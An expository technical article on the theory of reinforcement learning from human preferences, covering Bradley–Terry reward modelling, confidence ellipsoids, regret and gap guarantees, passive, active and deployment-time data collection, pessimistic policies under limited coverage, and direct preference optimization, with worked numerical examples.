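# Passive, active and deployment-time data collection in reinforcement learning from human preferences, and what each can guarantee

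## How a reward and a policy are learned from pairwise preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People find it hard to score a summary or a piece of advice numerically, but much easier to pick the better of two. Developers collect these choices, fit a scoring function to them, and train the system to produce responses that score highly. Researchers have applied RLHF to games, robots and recommender systems, and developers have used it to train ChatGPT and the large language models that followed it.

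A company can buy a fixed dataset of comparisons, let the learning algorithm pick the pairs that people judge, or gather answers from users while the product is running. This choice heavily affects what anyone can prove about the final system, but the proofs share one set of definitions, most of which are older than language models.

### The loop

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI published in 2022, as its main example. InstructGPT's developers started with a language model already trained on text. They took prompts, the texts the model responds to, from an existing collection, had models write several responses to each, and asked a person to rank the responses. They used the rankings to fit a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and a response and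 returns a number. They then adjusted the language model with a reinforcement learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, so that its responses earned higher numbers. When a prompt has only two responses, the ranking is a choice between them, which the literature calls preference feedback.

The developers can also repeat the process. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes the general process as a cycle of collecting a new comparison, refitting the reward model and, if desired, updating the policy. A policy is the rule that chooses a response to a prompt, and in practice it is the language model itself.

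Theorists usually treat learning from preferences as a contextual bandit, a decision problem with a single step. The learner receives a context (the prompt) and picks an action (the response), which does not affect the next prompt. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) emphasises that the learner here sees only which of two actions a person preferred, whereas in an ordinary contextual bandit it sees the reward of its action.

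### From choices to rewards

Let r(x, a) stand for the true reward of response a to prompt x: how good people find it, on a scale that nobody observes directly. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, ties this hidden quantity to the choices that people make:

P(a preferred to a′) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, a′)), where σ(w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)).

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, which rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and more than 99% for a difference of 5.

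The model began as a way of ranking players or teams from match results, and it is not obvious why it should also describe people comparing texts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of conditions under which it does. Each annotator perceives the true reward of a response plus a personal bias, and picks the response with the larger total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution across annotators, the share who prefer a is exactly the formula above. If the difference is Gaussian instead, the result is a slightly different curve, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Using the logistic curve therefore means making an assumption about how annotators disagree, and real answers can violate it.

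The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so comparisons cannot reveal the rewards' absolute values. Take one prompt with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. B beats A 73% of the time, C beats A 88% of the time, and C beats B 73% of the time. Rewards of 10, 11 and 12 would produce the same percentages, so no amount of comparison data is enough to tell the two sets apart. If people only compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt also leaves every prediction unchanged. This does not affect the policy, which only has to choose among responses to one prompt at a time.

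Comparisons can also reveal the spacing between rewards, but only because people answer inconsistently. Rewards of 0, 2 and 4 keep the order, but under them B would beat A 88% of the time, and enough comparisons would expose the error. If everybody always picked the better response, the comparisons would reveal only the order of the three. Sun and colleagues argue that a policy needs only the order to find the best response, and they train reward models on that basis without the Bradley–Terry formula. A theorem about how much reward a policy loses also requires the spacing.

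### Linear rewards and maximum likelihood

A language model can write far more responses than people could score individually. In typical preference data, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. Estimating N unrelated scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public chatbot ranking based on more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. Reward modelling works only because the model uses the same parameters to score every response, so a preference between one pair provides information about other pairs.

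Most of the theory makes the sharing as simple as possible and assumes a linear reward,

r(x, a) = φ(x, a)·θ*.

The feature map φ turns a prompt and a response into a list of d numbers. The learner knows φ, which stays fixed, but not the d weights in θ*. One can obtain φ by removing the last layer of a trained language model and using the numbers that fed into it; θ* then serves as a new last layer. In the experiments of Li and colleagues with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, d is 4,096. The proofs also assume that no feature vector has norm greater than L and that the norm of θ* is at most B (unrelated to response B). Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the feature map is a simplification, because InstructGPT's developers could keep training the whole network while fitting the reward. The theorems therefore apply only to the last layer of a reward model whose other layers are fixed.

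In the example, responses A, B and C have features (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and θ* = (1, 2). The two features could represent politeness and accuracy, so that A has neither, B is polite, C is accurate, and people care twice as much about accuracy as about politeness. For each compared pair, z is one response's feature vector minus the other's.

| Pair | Feature difference z | Reward difference z·θ* | How often the first-named wins |
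|---|---|---|---|
| B and A | (1, 0) | 1 | 73% |
| C and A | (0, 1) | 2 | 88% |
| C and B | (−1, 1) | 1 | 73% |

Suppose y is 1 if the person prefers the first-named response and 0 otherwise. A candidate θ predicts y = 1 with probability σ(z·θ), and its logistic loss on that answer is

−y log σ(z·θ) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(z·θ)).

The loss is small when the candidate θ gives a high probability to the person's actual answer. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the weights θ̂ that minimise the total loss over all comparisons. These weights make the observed answers most probable. The method is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences.

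If B beats A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the estimate of the first weight is log(73/27), or 0.99. If C beats A in 88 of another 100, the estimate of the second weight is 1.99. The fitted model then predicts that C beats B 73% of the time, although nobody has compared C with B. These figures depend partly on chance. With the same true rewards, B could easily have won 69 or 77 times, and the estimate of the first weight would have been 0.80 or 1.21.

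For more features there is no such formula, but the problem is convex, so standard numerical methods find the minimum (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024, *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*). The gradient of the loss on one answer is (σ(z·θ) − y)z, the forecast error times the feature difference. An answer to which the model already gave a probability near 1 therefore hardly changes the estimate. If response B wins all of its first three comparisons with A, which has a 39% chance, the loss keeps falling as the first weight grows, and only the bound B on θ keeps the estimate finite.

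Zhu and colleagues also require the entries of θ to sum to zero. This removes an ambiguity that arises when every response has its own coordinate, because adding the same number to every coordinate then leaves all reward differences unchanged. The example does not need this condition because A's features fix its reward at 0, and the feature differences (1, 0) and (0, 1) each isolate one weight.

A learner that refits after every comparison has to reprocess all the earlier ones each time. Li and colleagues avoid this with an update that uses only the newest comparison and a running matrix, so the computation per step does not grow with the number of past comparisons.

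The simplest policy based on θ̂ is the greedy one, which chooses the response a with the highest estimated reward φ(x, a)·θ̂. A language model has too many possible responses to check them all, so developers use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. They usually include a KL penalty, a term that lowers the training objective as the policy moves away from a reference model.

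*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes a mismatch in this procedure: the reward model is fitted to predict comparisons but is then used to choose a policy. If people only ever compare A with B, the second weight never enters the loss, so the estimates (0.99, 5) and (0.99, −5) fit the answers equally well. The greedy policy chooses C under one estimate and B under the other. Proving anything about the policy therefore requires knowing which parts of θ̂ the comparisons determine.

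### The data matrix and the confidence ellipsoid

The record of what people have compared is the matrix

V = λI + Σ zzᵀ,

where the sum runs over all compared pairs, I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number that keeps V invertible. For a direction u in feature space, uᵀVu equals λ‖u‖² plus the sum of all the (z·u)². Every comparison contributes according to how far its two responses differed along u. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, a paper of 2019 on a related problem, uses the apt name "information matrix".

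The quantity that appears in nearly every theorem uses the inverse of V:

‖u‖ under V⁻¹ = √(uᵀV⁻¹u).

The norm of a direction u is large when the comparisons carry little information about u. Take 99 comparisons of B with A and set λ = 1. V then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The direction from A to B, (1, 0), has norm 0.1. The direction from A to C, (0, 1), has norm 1, the same as before any comparisons. The direction from B to C has norm about 1.005, so knowing B well relative to A does not help place it relative to C. V does not depend on the answers, so a learner can calculate how much information a comparison would add before asking anyone to make it.

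A confidence ellipsoid is the set of all θ whose distance from θ̂, measured as √((θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂)), is at most some radius β. It is narrow along directions that the comparisons have explored and wide along the rest. In the example its half-width is β/10 for the first weight and β for the second. If θ* lies inside, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, for every direction u at once,

|u·θ̂ − u·θ*| ≤ β × (‖u‖ under V⁻¹).

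The error in any estimated reward difference is thus at most a common radius times a number that the learner can compute.

The tools come from *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011), which studies a learner that observes noisy rewards directly and fits them by least squares. The paper shows how large β must be for the ellipsoid to contain θ* with high probability. Its proof allows each data point to depend on all earlier ones, which is necessary when a learner picks its own comparisons. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) still builds its ellipsoid from the same kind of matrix and the same bound on accumulated noise.

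Preferences need one more step because the curvature of the logistic loss varies. At the true θ*, the gradient of the total loss is a sum of terms (σ(z·θ*) − y)z, each of which is noise with mean zero. The V⁻¹-norm of this sum stays around √d, up to logarithmic factors. The curvature of the loss limits how far this noise can move the estimate. It equals Σ σ′(z·θ)zzᵀ, where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. The non-linearity coefficient κ is the largest value of 1/σ′ over the reward differences that L and B permit, and it is large when some preferences are almost certain. The curvature is therefore at least 1/κ times Σ zzᵀ.

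Let D be the distance from θ* to θ̂, measured with V. Moving from θ* to θ̂, the noise can lower the loss by at most about √d × D, while the curvature raises it by at least about D²/(2κ), apart from a small correction for λ. Since θ̂ has the lowest loss, the decrease must be at least as large as the increase, so D is at most of order κ√d. Li and colleagues attribute this radius to earlier work on maximum likelihood and prove √(κd) for their own estimator. Zhu and colleagues give an equivalent result but write V as an average over the n comparisons instead of a sum, so their error shrinks as 1/√n, whereas here the radius stays the same and V grows.

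The ellipsoid also bounds the reward a greedy policy can lose. Suppose the policy chooses response â when a* is best, and let u be the features of a* minus those of â. Because the policy is greedy, the estimate θ̂ scores â at least as high as a*, so u·θ̂ ≤ 0. The reward lost, u·θ*, is therefore at most u·θ* − u·θ̂, which is at most β times the norm of u under V⁻¹. Das and colleagues build their proof on this inequality. A learner's choice of comparisons can influence only V in this bound.

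### Gap, regret and the wording of guarantees

Two measures of success recur in the literature. The sub-optimality gap concerns only the policy π̂ that comes out at the end:

gap = average over prompts x of [r(x, π*(x)) − r(x, π̂(x))],

where π* always gives the best response. In the example a final policy that gives B has a gap of 1, and one that gives A has a gap of 2. Das and colleagues take the worst prompt in place of the average, which is a much harsher standard. A policy that loses 2 units on one prompt in a thousand and nothing elsewhere has an average gap of 0.002 and a worst-case gap of 2.

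Regret adds up what people lose while learning is still going on. Li and colleagues define it for a system that shows users two responses in each of T rounds, and both of them count:

regret = sum over rounds t of [r(xₜ, π*(xₜ)) − ½(r(xₜ, aₜ) + r(xₜ, a′ₜ))].

A round that shows A and B adds 1.5 to the regret, a round that shows B and C adds 0.5, and a round that shows C twice adds nothing. Showing C twice also provides no information, because then z = 0. Regret can keep growing while the system improves. If it grows like √T, the average regret per round shrinks like 1/√T.

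Answers are random, and an unlucky run of them can mislead any method, so theorems about either measure hold "with probability at least 1 − δ". If the assumptions are true and one repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh answers, the bound would fail in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions. The theorems don't limit how badly the method does in those repetitions. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that in their setting the regret after t rounds could then be as large as t, which may add tδ to the average regret, and that setting δ = 1/t keeps this addition to at most 1. Choosing a small δ loosens the bounds only slightly, because they depend on log(1/δ), which rises from 3.0 to 7.6 when δ falls from 0.05 to 0.0005.

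The guarantees also differ in when they apply. The ellipsoid of Li and colleagues contains θ* in all rounds simultaneously with probability 1 − δ, which is necessary if the learner uses it in every round to decide what to show next. Zhu and colleagues work with a fixed dataset and need their ellipsoid only once, so their logarithmic factors are slightly better.

The notation Õ(·) hides constants and logarithms, and so most of those factors. A gap of Õ(1/√T) roughly halves when the number of comparisons quadruples, but the notation doesn't show how large the gap is to begin with. The radius that Li and colleagues prove contains the square of log(t/δ). With δ = 0.05 and 30,000 comparisons, the number in their experiments on a fixed dataset, that square is about 177, while √30,000 is about 173. The hidden factor therefore roughly cancels the reduction from dividing by √T, even before counting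 constants. Bounds of this kind describe how fast the error falls as comparisons accumulate, but they are not a reliable way to decide how many comparisons to collect.

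## Who chooses the prompts, the responses and the questions

Whoever chooses the prompts and responses determines the matrix V, and therefore what the learner can find out. In *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, an earlier version of their paper on one-pass reward modelling, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) divide the theory by who makes these choices. In passive collection the learner receives a fixed set of prompts, response pairs and answers. In active collection it picks the prompt and both responses, then asks a person to compare them. In deployment-time collection a user supplies the prompt and the learner picks the two responses.

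The settings also differ in what counts as success. In passive and active collection, only the final policy matters, so an active learner can show annotators terrible responses without penalty. In deployment, each terrible response adds to the system's regret, however much the learner gains from the feedback.

### Arrangements between the three settings

Often the prompts and responses already exist and only the answers are missing. In pool-based learning, the learner picks a batch of pairs from this existing pool, has people label them, refits the model and picks again. Li and colleagues describe their active method as pool-based. In their theory, the learner can combine any prompt with any two responses, but in their experiments it selects 6,400 examples from an existing dataset with about 64,000 prompts. The difference matters because a pool limits what the learner can find out. If no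 pair in the pool contains response C, no selection rule can determine C's reward.

Uncertainty is the usual criterion for choosing pairs, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also lists the diversity of the questions, how easy they are to answer and what they cost.

In stream-based learning, examples arrive one at a time and the learner decides whether to ask about each. Suppose it asks only if the norm of the feature difference under V⁻¹ is above 0.5. After the 99 comparisons of B with A in the earlier example, it would stop asking about that pair, whose norm is 0.1, but would still ask about C and A, whose norm is 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) applies this idea to preferences, with the aim of keeping both the regret and the number of questions low. Its regret counts only one of the two responses. Li and colleagues point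 out that this lets a learner give the user one good response and use the other purely to explore, which their own definition of regret would penalise.

Iterative collection is closer to what language model developers do. The learner draws prompts at random, samples responses from its current model, collects a large batch of answers and only then updates. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) justifies the large batches on the grounds that updating a language model takes a lot of compute. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also lets the learner start with a fixed dataset and keep using it, which it calls hybrid learning.

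| Arrangement | Who or what supplies the prompt | Who or what supplies the responses | Which pairs people judge | What is scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Fixed dataset | Fixed dataset | All, before learning starts | Final policy |
| Active | Learner | Learner | Every pair the learner puts together | Final policy |
| Deployment-time | User | Learner | Every pair shown | Both responses in every round |
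| Pool-based | Existing pool | Existing pool | Those the learner selects | Final policy |
| Stream-based | User, one prompt at a time | Learner | Those the learner considers worth a question | Every round, plus the number of questions |
| Iterative | Random draw | Current model | Every pair in the batch | Final policy |

### Two meanings of "online" and two of "passive"

"Online" can mean that people keep giving new answers during training, as it does in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue texts in a given style and to write summaries. In their online runs, labellers judged responses from the current policy, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. In their offline runs, labellers judged only responses from the original model.

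But even in the offline runs, the policy generated about two million new responses during training, and the fixed reward model scored every one. Each score is just φ(x, a)·θ̂, so it adds no information beyond the human comparisons already collected. If people have compared only A and B, scoring a million copies of C leaves the second weight as uncertain as before. Many researchers would also call this training online, because the policy learns from responses it has just produced, but for the proofs it is very different from collecting new human comparisons.

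New human labels mattered in only some of the experiments. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with online data collection 71% of the time. For the style tasks, where both policies were trained on 5,000 labels, they had no clear preference. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks may need very little data.

Li and colleagues use "online" in another sense. They apply "online RLHF" even to passive collection, because their method updates the estimate after each comparison, even when the comparisons come from a fixed dataset.

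"Passive" is just as ambiguous. Li and colleagues use it to mean that the learner has no control over the data. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses "passive exploration" to mean that the learner samples both responses from its current policy and relies on the policy's randomness for variety. This learner does influence the data, since changing the policy changes the responses that people see, but it doesn't deliberately try uncertain responses. If the policy gives C 95% of the time and B 5% of the time, two independent samples match in about 90% of rounds, and A never appears.

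Chen and colleagues use the term "active exploration" for adding a bonus to responses whose reward could still be high. The prompts still arrive at random, so this method is also not active collection as the table defines it. It is clearer to keep "passive collection" for fixed datasets and to describe the other methods as sampling from the current model, with or without an exploration bonus.

### How developers have collected preferences

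Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games by asking people to compare pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. The clips showed the current policy's behaviour. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had three reward models predict the answer to each, and asked about the pairs on which the predictions varied most. This selection did not help on every task. The procedure is active, but the learner could choose only from behaviour its policy had already produced, so it resembles choosing from a pool that the policy keeps refilling. The two clips in a pair generally began from different situations, so people were not comparing two responses to the same prompt.

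Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the answers at the beginning of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played extremely long rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and it received no new answers as the agent's behaviour changed.

Five years later, the company Anthropic used conversations. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to write to a language model about anything they liked. At each turn the worker saw two responses and chose one, and the conversation continued from there. The researchers collected the data in three stages:

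- about 86,000 comparisons of responses from an initial model;
- about 54,000 with a model that usually wrote 16 candidates and used a reward model to pick the best;
- about 22,000 with models already trained by RLHF, which the researchers replaced roughly every week for about five weeks.

As at deployment, a person writes the prompt and the system supplies the responses. But the crowdworkers were paid, and only the resulting model mattered. In one part of the project, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful of each pair. A learner judged by regret would have scored very badly, even though the exercise was meant to produce such responses. Knowing who writes the prompt is therefore not enough to identify the setting.

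The conversations didn't fit the contextual bandit perfectly either, because a crowdworker's next message depended on the response they had just chosen. A conversation typically contained about four comparisons, so this affected much of the data.

Bai and colleagues call the last stage "online" but acknowledge that this is unconventional, because they trained a new model in each iteration instead of continuing to train the same one. They also worried that RLHF makes a model's responses less varied, which would make the new comparisons less varied too. They partly addressed this by showing responses from several versions of the model at once.

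Meta did something similar on a larger scale. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two variants of the model, with different settings for randomness. Meta collected more than 1.4 million of these comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions with RLHF. Before each round of training, it gathered new comparisons with the latest version, because a reward model can quickly become inaccurate on kinds of response it has not seen. Between batches, the developers sampled several responses to each prompt, scored them with their best reward model and trained on the highest-scoring one. The project was thus online in both senses, using new human comparisons and new machine-scored responses. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) cites both Anthropic's project and Llama 2 as examples of online iterative RLHF.

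Meta also adjusted the prompts for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes making them more complex as the model improved, to target its remaining weaknesses. Active collection has the same aim, but Meta's developers relied on quality reviews and human judgement. A theorem about active collection applies only if the choices follow the rule in its proof, so it does not cover a procedure like Meta's.

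*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is a public dataset from NVIDIA. For its programming and multilingual parts, the company took prompts from ShareGPT, an existing collection of chatbot conversations. It generated responses with 17 models that were popular in August 2024, always pairing two different models, and required three to five annotators for each pair. Developers who download the dataset have none of the control NVIDIA had over it, so the same comparisons can be active or iterative for the company that collects them and passive for everyone who uses them afterwards. A developer who trains a new model on them learns what people thought of older models' responses.

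*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) took 200,000 training prompts from an internal repository that the company routinely uses to train models after their initial training on text. The prompts came in random order. In one version of the algorithm, the model wrote 16 responses to each prompt and the system picked two at random for comparison. In another, the system chose the two using an estimate of the uncertainty in the rewards. This second version actively chooses responses but not prompts, and is judged only on its final policy, so it falls between the rows of the table. The experiment used simulated answers, and the paper does not document how Google collects preferences for its products.

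Anthropic disclosed much less about its data collection after 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found nothing further about how the company selects prompts. Anthropic mentioned adding some feedback in languages other than English for Claude 2, released in 2023, but the survey found no figures for how much human feedback that model or later ones used. There is too little information to place Anthropic's later models in any row of the table.

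### Batches and AI judges

In the simplest theory, the learner sees each answer before choosing the next question, but real projects send out many questions at once. Asghari and colleagues compare several schedules that all use batches of 64. Their offline method collects every batch with the initial model, a periodic method trains a new model after every 400 batches (25,600 comparisons), and an online method updates the model after each batch. Such procedures range from a fixed dataset, which is a single enormous batch collected with the initial model, to the fully sequential setting, where each batch contains one comparison.

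A learner that has to wait for answers can still plan its questions, because it can update V as soon as it has chosen one. After the 99 comparisons of B with A, the most uncertain pair is B and C, with norm 1.005. Adding one comparison of B and C to V lowers this to 0.71, whatever the person answers. The learner can then use the new V to choose the next question in the batch, which keeps it from filling all 64 places with near copies of the same pair. It cannot adjust its estimate of the rewards until the answers arrive. The method of Li and colleagues weights each comparison by the slope of the logistic function at the current estimate, so batching makes it somewhat less precise.

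Asghari and colleagues use an AI judge, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google had trained on real human feedback. The judge scores both responses, converts the difference into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and uses that probability to draw a random answer. These answers give the smaller model in training new information about the judge's rewards, but they contain no new human feedback. Because the judge doesn't change, the procedure is online with respect to human preferences only in the sense that it generates new responses. A guarantee that the learner approaches the best policy would mean the best policy according to the Gemini-based reward model, and more queries would not correct that model's errors.

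How much this matters depends on how closely the judge's preferences match people's. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data automatically, tested this on 300 prompts with two responses each. Human annotators agreed with one another almost 80% of the time. Agreement between humans and language models was close to 80% or higher, and reached 90% for one pairing. The language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. *TaP* concludes that the models' answers reliably reflect human preferences. On these prompts, a model's answer seems to predict one person's answer about as well as another person's would. The models' agreement with each other is weaker evidence, because models with the same bias would also agree.

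## Passive collection and the need for coverage

When the dataset is fixed, the learner cannot change V. Its estimate θ̂ is accurate in some directions and unreliable in others, and the learner can only choose how to turn that estimate into a policy. Zhu and colleagues show that the greedy policy can fail on datasets of any size, while a more cautious policy succeeds with the same data. The guarantee for the cautious policy depends on coverage, meaning how well the comparisons inform the learner about the responses a good policy would give.

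### A greedy policy that more data does not help

The counterexample of Zhu and colleagues has one prompt and four responses. The true weights are −1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second. (A third feature is zero for every response, so the table omits it.)

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | n − 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 | n |
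| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 |

People compare response 1 with response 2 in all but one of the n comparisons, and these determine the second weight. The estimate of the first weight depends only on the remaining comparison, between responses 2 and 3. Response 3 is better, but response 2 still wins 27% of the time. When response 2 wins, the likelihood rises with the first weight, so the estimate is positive. Response 1 then appears better than response 4, and response 2 better than response 3. The greedy policy therefore picks response 1 or 2 and loses at least 1 unit of reward. More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 do not correct the mistake, and Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss of reward is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

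The reward estimate still converges in the sense that the maximum likelihood theorem guarantees. Dividing the squared radius of the ellipsoid by n gives a bound of order κ²(d + log(1/δ))/n on the squared error of the estimated reward differences, averaged over the compared pairs. The error in the first weight affects only one of the n pairs, so its contribution to the average shrinks like 1/n. A developer who tested this reward model on new comparisons from the same source would almost always see responses 1 and 2, and would probably not notice the error.

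### The pessimistic policy and its bound

Pessimism means choosing the policy whose reward is highest under the worst estimate still consistent with the data. Let f(π) be the average over prompts of φ(x, π(x)), the features of the responses that policy π gives. The lowest average reward that the ellipsoid allows for π, relative to a baseline vector v, is

L(π) = θ̂·(f(π) − v) − β × (‖f(π) − v‖ under V⁻¹).

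The first term is the estimated reward, and the second is a penalty for uncertainty. The pessimistic policy π̂ maximises L.

In the counterexample, let v be the features of response 3, so that L is 0 for that response. If the ellipsoid contains θ*, L cannot exceed the true reward of any response, so it is at most −0.9 for response 1 and −1 for response 2. The pessimistic policy therefore picks response 3 or 4, and its gap is at most 0.1. As n grows, the penalty on response 4 shrinks like 1/√n and the policy eventually picks it, although nobody has compared it with any other response. The penalty shrinks because response 4 differs from response 3 exactly as response 1 differs from response 2, and people have compared responses 1 and 2 many times. With linear rewards, the data must cover the relevant directions in feature space but need not include the response itself.

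Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ 2β × (‖f(π*) − v‖ under V⁻¹).

The proof writes R(π) for the true average reward relative to the baseline, θ*·(f(π) − v), and splits the gap into three differences:

gap = [R(π*) − L(π*)] + [L(π*) − L(π̂)] + [L(π̂) − R(π̂)].

The middle difference is at most zero because π̂ maximises L. The last is at most zero because L is the lowest value over the ellipsoid, which contains θ*. This leaves the first difference, which is the amount by which L underestimates the value of the best policy. The worst-case weights are at most β from θ̂, and θ̂ is at most β from θ*, which gives the factor of 2β.

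The greedy policy replaces L with the plain estimate θ̂·(f(π) − v), so the last difference becomes the amount by which the learner overestimates its chosen policy. This can be large because the learner chose that policy for its high estimate, which may result from an error. In the counterexample, the loss comes from overestimating response 1 or 2. A pessimistic learner can still miss a good response that the data barely cover, but uncertainty about any other response does not add to the loss. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a 2025 review of the wider theory, illustrates this with three options, where a pessimistic learner misses the best one but loses no more than the uncertainty about it.

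No other method could do much better in general. Zhu and colleagues construct a hard case with d/3 prompts and three responses to each. People usually compare the second response with the third, and only occasionally the first with the third. The first is either slightly better or slightly worse than the second, and the learner must work out which from the rare comparisons. Let Λ be the norm of the best policy's features when V is an average over comparisons instead of a sum. Once n is large enough, every method has a gap of order Λ√(d/n) on some problem of this kind. The pessimistic bound depends on Λ, d and n in the same way but also contains κ, which the lower bound does not. Li and colleagues reduce the dependence on κ, but their bound still contains a coverage term for the best policy.

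The results extend to rankings of several responses, such as those collected for InstructGPT. Zhu and colleagues show that a developer can split each ranking into pairs and fit the reward model to the pairs as before, although fitting the probability of the whole ranking uses the data more efficiently when there are many rankings.

### What happens when nobody compares C

In the running example, A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2. Suppose all n comparisons are between A and B, and λ = 1. With A as the baseline, the uncertainty about B is 1/√(n + 1), while the uncertainty about C stays at 1 however large n is.

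L is 0 for A and θ̂₁ − β/√(n + 1) for B, where θ̂₁ is the estimated first weight. The answers contain no information about the second weight, so the ellipsoid has to allow every value within the norm bound, including negative ones, which makes L negative for C. The pessimistic policy may choose A at first, but with enough comparisons it always chooses B. Its gap is then 1, and the theorem's bound is 2β for every n.

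A greedy learner's estimate of the second weight is arbitrary, so the learner might choose C by luck. Pessimism protects against cases where such an estimate leads to a terrible response, but it is not better on every problem.

### Why the bound needs a baseline

Without v, the bound can fail to shrink even when the data are adequate. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison has the feature difference (0, 1), so the first weight cannot be estimated from people's answers. The learner can compare the responses without that weight, because it adds the same amount to both rewards. But (1, 1) has a component in the unexplored direction, so if λ = 1, its norm under V⁻¹ stays above 1 for every n. Subtracting v = (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), whose norm is 1/√(n + 1).

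The choice of v also affects the policy. Subtracting v from every feature vector leaves the greedy policy unchanged, but it changes the uncertainty penalties, which are zero for a response whose features equal v. In effect, the learner falls back on v when it is unsure. If C were the baseline in the running example, A and B would be uncertain relative to C, and a pessimistic learner would choose C if β were large enough. That choice happens to be right if C's reward is 2, but if the reward were −2, the learner would have the same data, make the same choice and lose 3. The theorem does not rule this out, because with C as the baseline the bound contains the uncertainty about B relative to C, which never shrinks.

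One must therefore choose v before knowing which response is best. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the feature vector that appears most often in the data, so that the comparisons cover as many responses as possible relative to v.

### Covering one good policy or every policy

The pessimistic bound still holds if any other policy π replaces π*, so the learned policy is at most 2β times the norm of f(π) − v worse than π. This is true for all π at once, so the learner can compete with the best policy that the data cover well. In the running example, that policy always gives B. Theorists call this a guarantee under single-policy coverage. A greedy learner needs all-policy coverage, since its errors could lead it to choose any policy.

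For models without linear features, theorists usually measure coverage by comparing probabilities. Suppose a reference model, π_ref, wrote the responses in the dataset. The coverage coefficient of a policy is

C(π) = average of π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) over the policy's own responses.

If π_ref gives A half the time, B 49% of the time and C 1% of the time, then C(π) is about 2 for the policy that always gives B and 100 for the one that always gives C. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to C(π), so competing with the policy that always gives C takes about 50 times as many comparisons as competing with the one that always gives B. C(π) doesn't account for what related responses have in common, so response 4 in the four-response counterexample would have an infinite coefficient even though the linear features cover it well.

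### Direct preference optimization

Many developers do without a separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO starts from the objective with a KL penalty,

average reward − α × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL is the average of log[π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)] over the policy's own responses. The papers call the weight β, but here that letter already stands for the radius of the ellipsoid. The policy that maximises this objective is

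π(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) exp(r(x, a)/α) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, a) = α log[π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)] + α log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. Putting the remaining term into the logistic loss, with a⁺ as the preferred response and a⁻ as the other, gives the DPO loss:

−log σ(α log[π(a⁺ | x) / π_ref(a⁺ | x)] − α log[π(a⁻ | x) / π_ref(a⁻ | x)]).

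The developer minimises this by adjusting the language model itself. Training requires neither a reward model nor any new responses.

This derivation led several researchers to describe DPO as equivalent to the usual two-stage procedure of fitting a reward model and then optimising a policy against it. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that the equivalence can fail when coverage is incomplete. The DPO loss depends only on how much the policy changes the odds between compared responses. Suppose the reference model gives A and B half the time each and never gives C. With α = 1 and unlimited data, DPO makes B about 2.7 times as likely as A. A policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities of 27%, 73% and 0% therefore has the same loss as one that gives them with probabilities of 2.7%, 7.3% and 90%.

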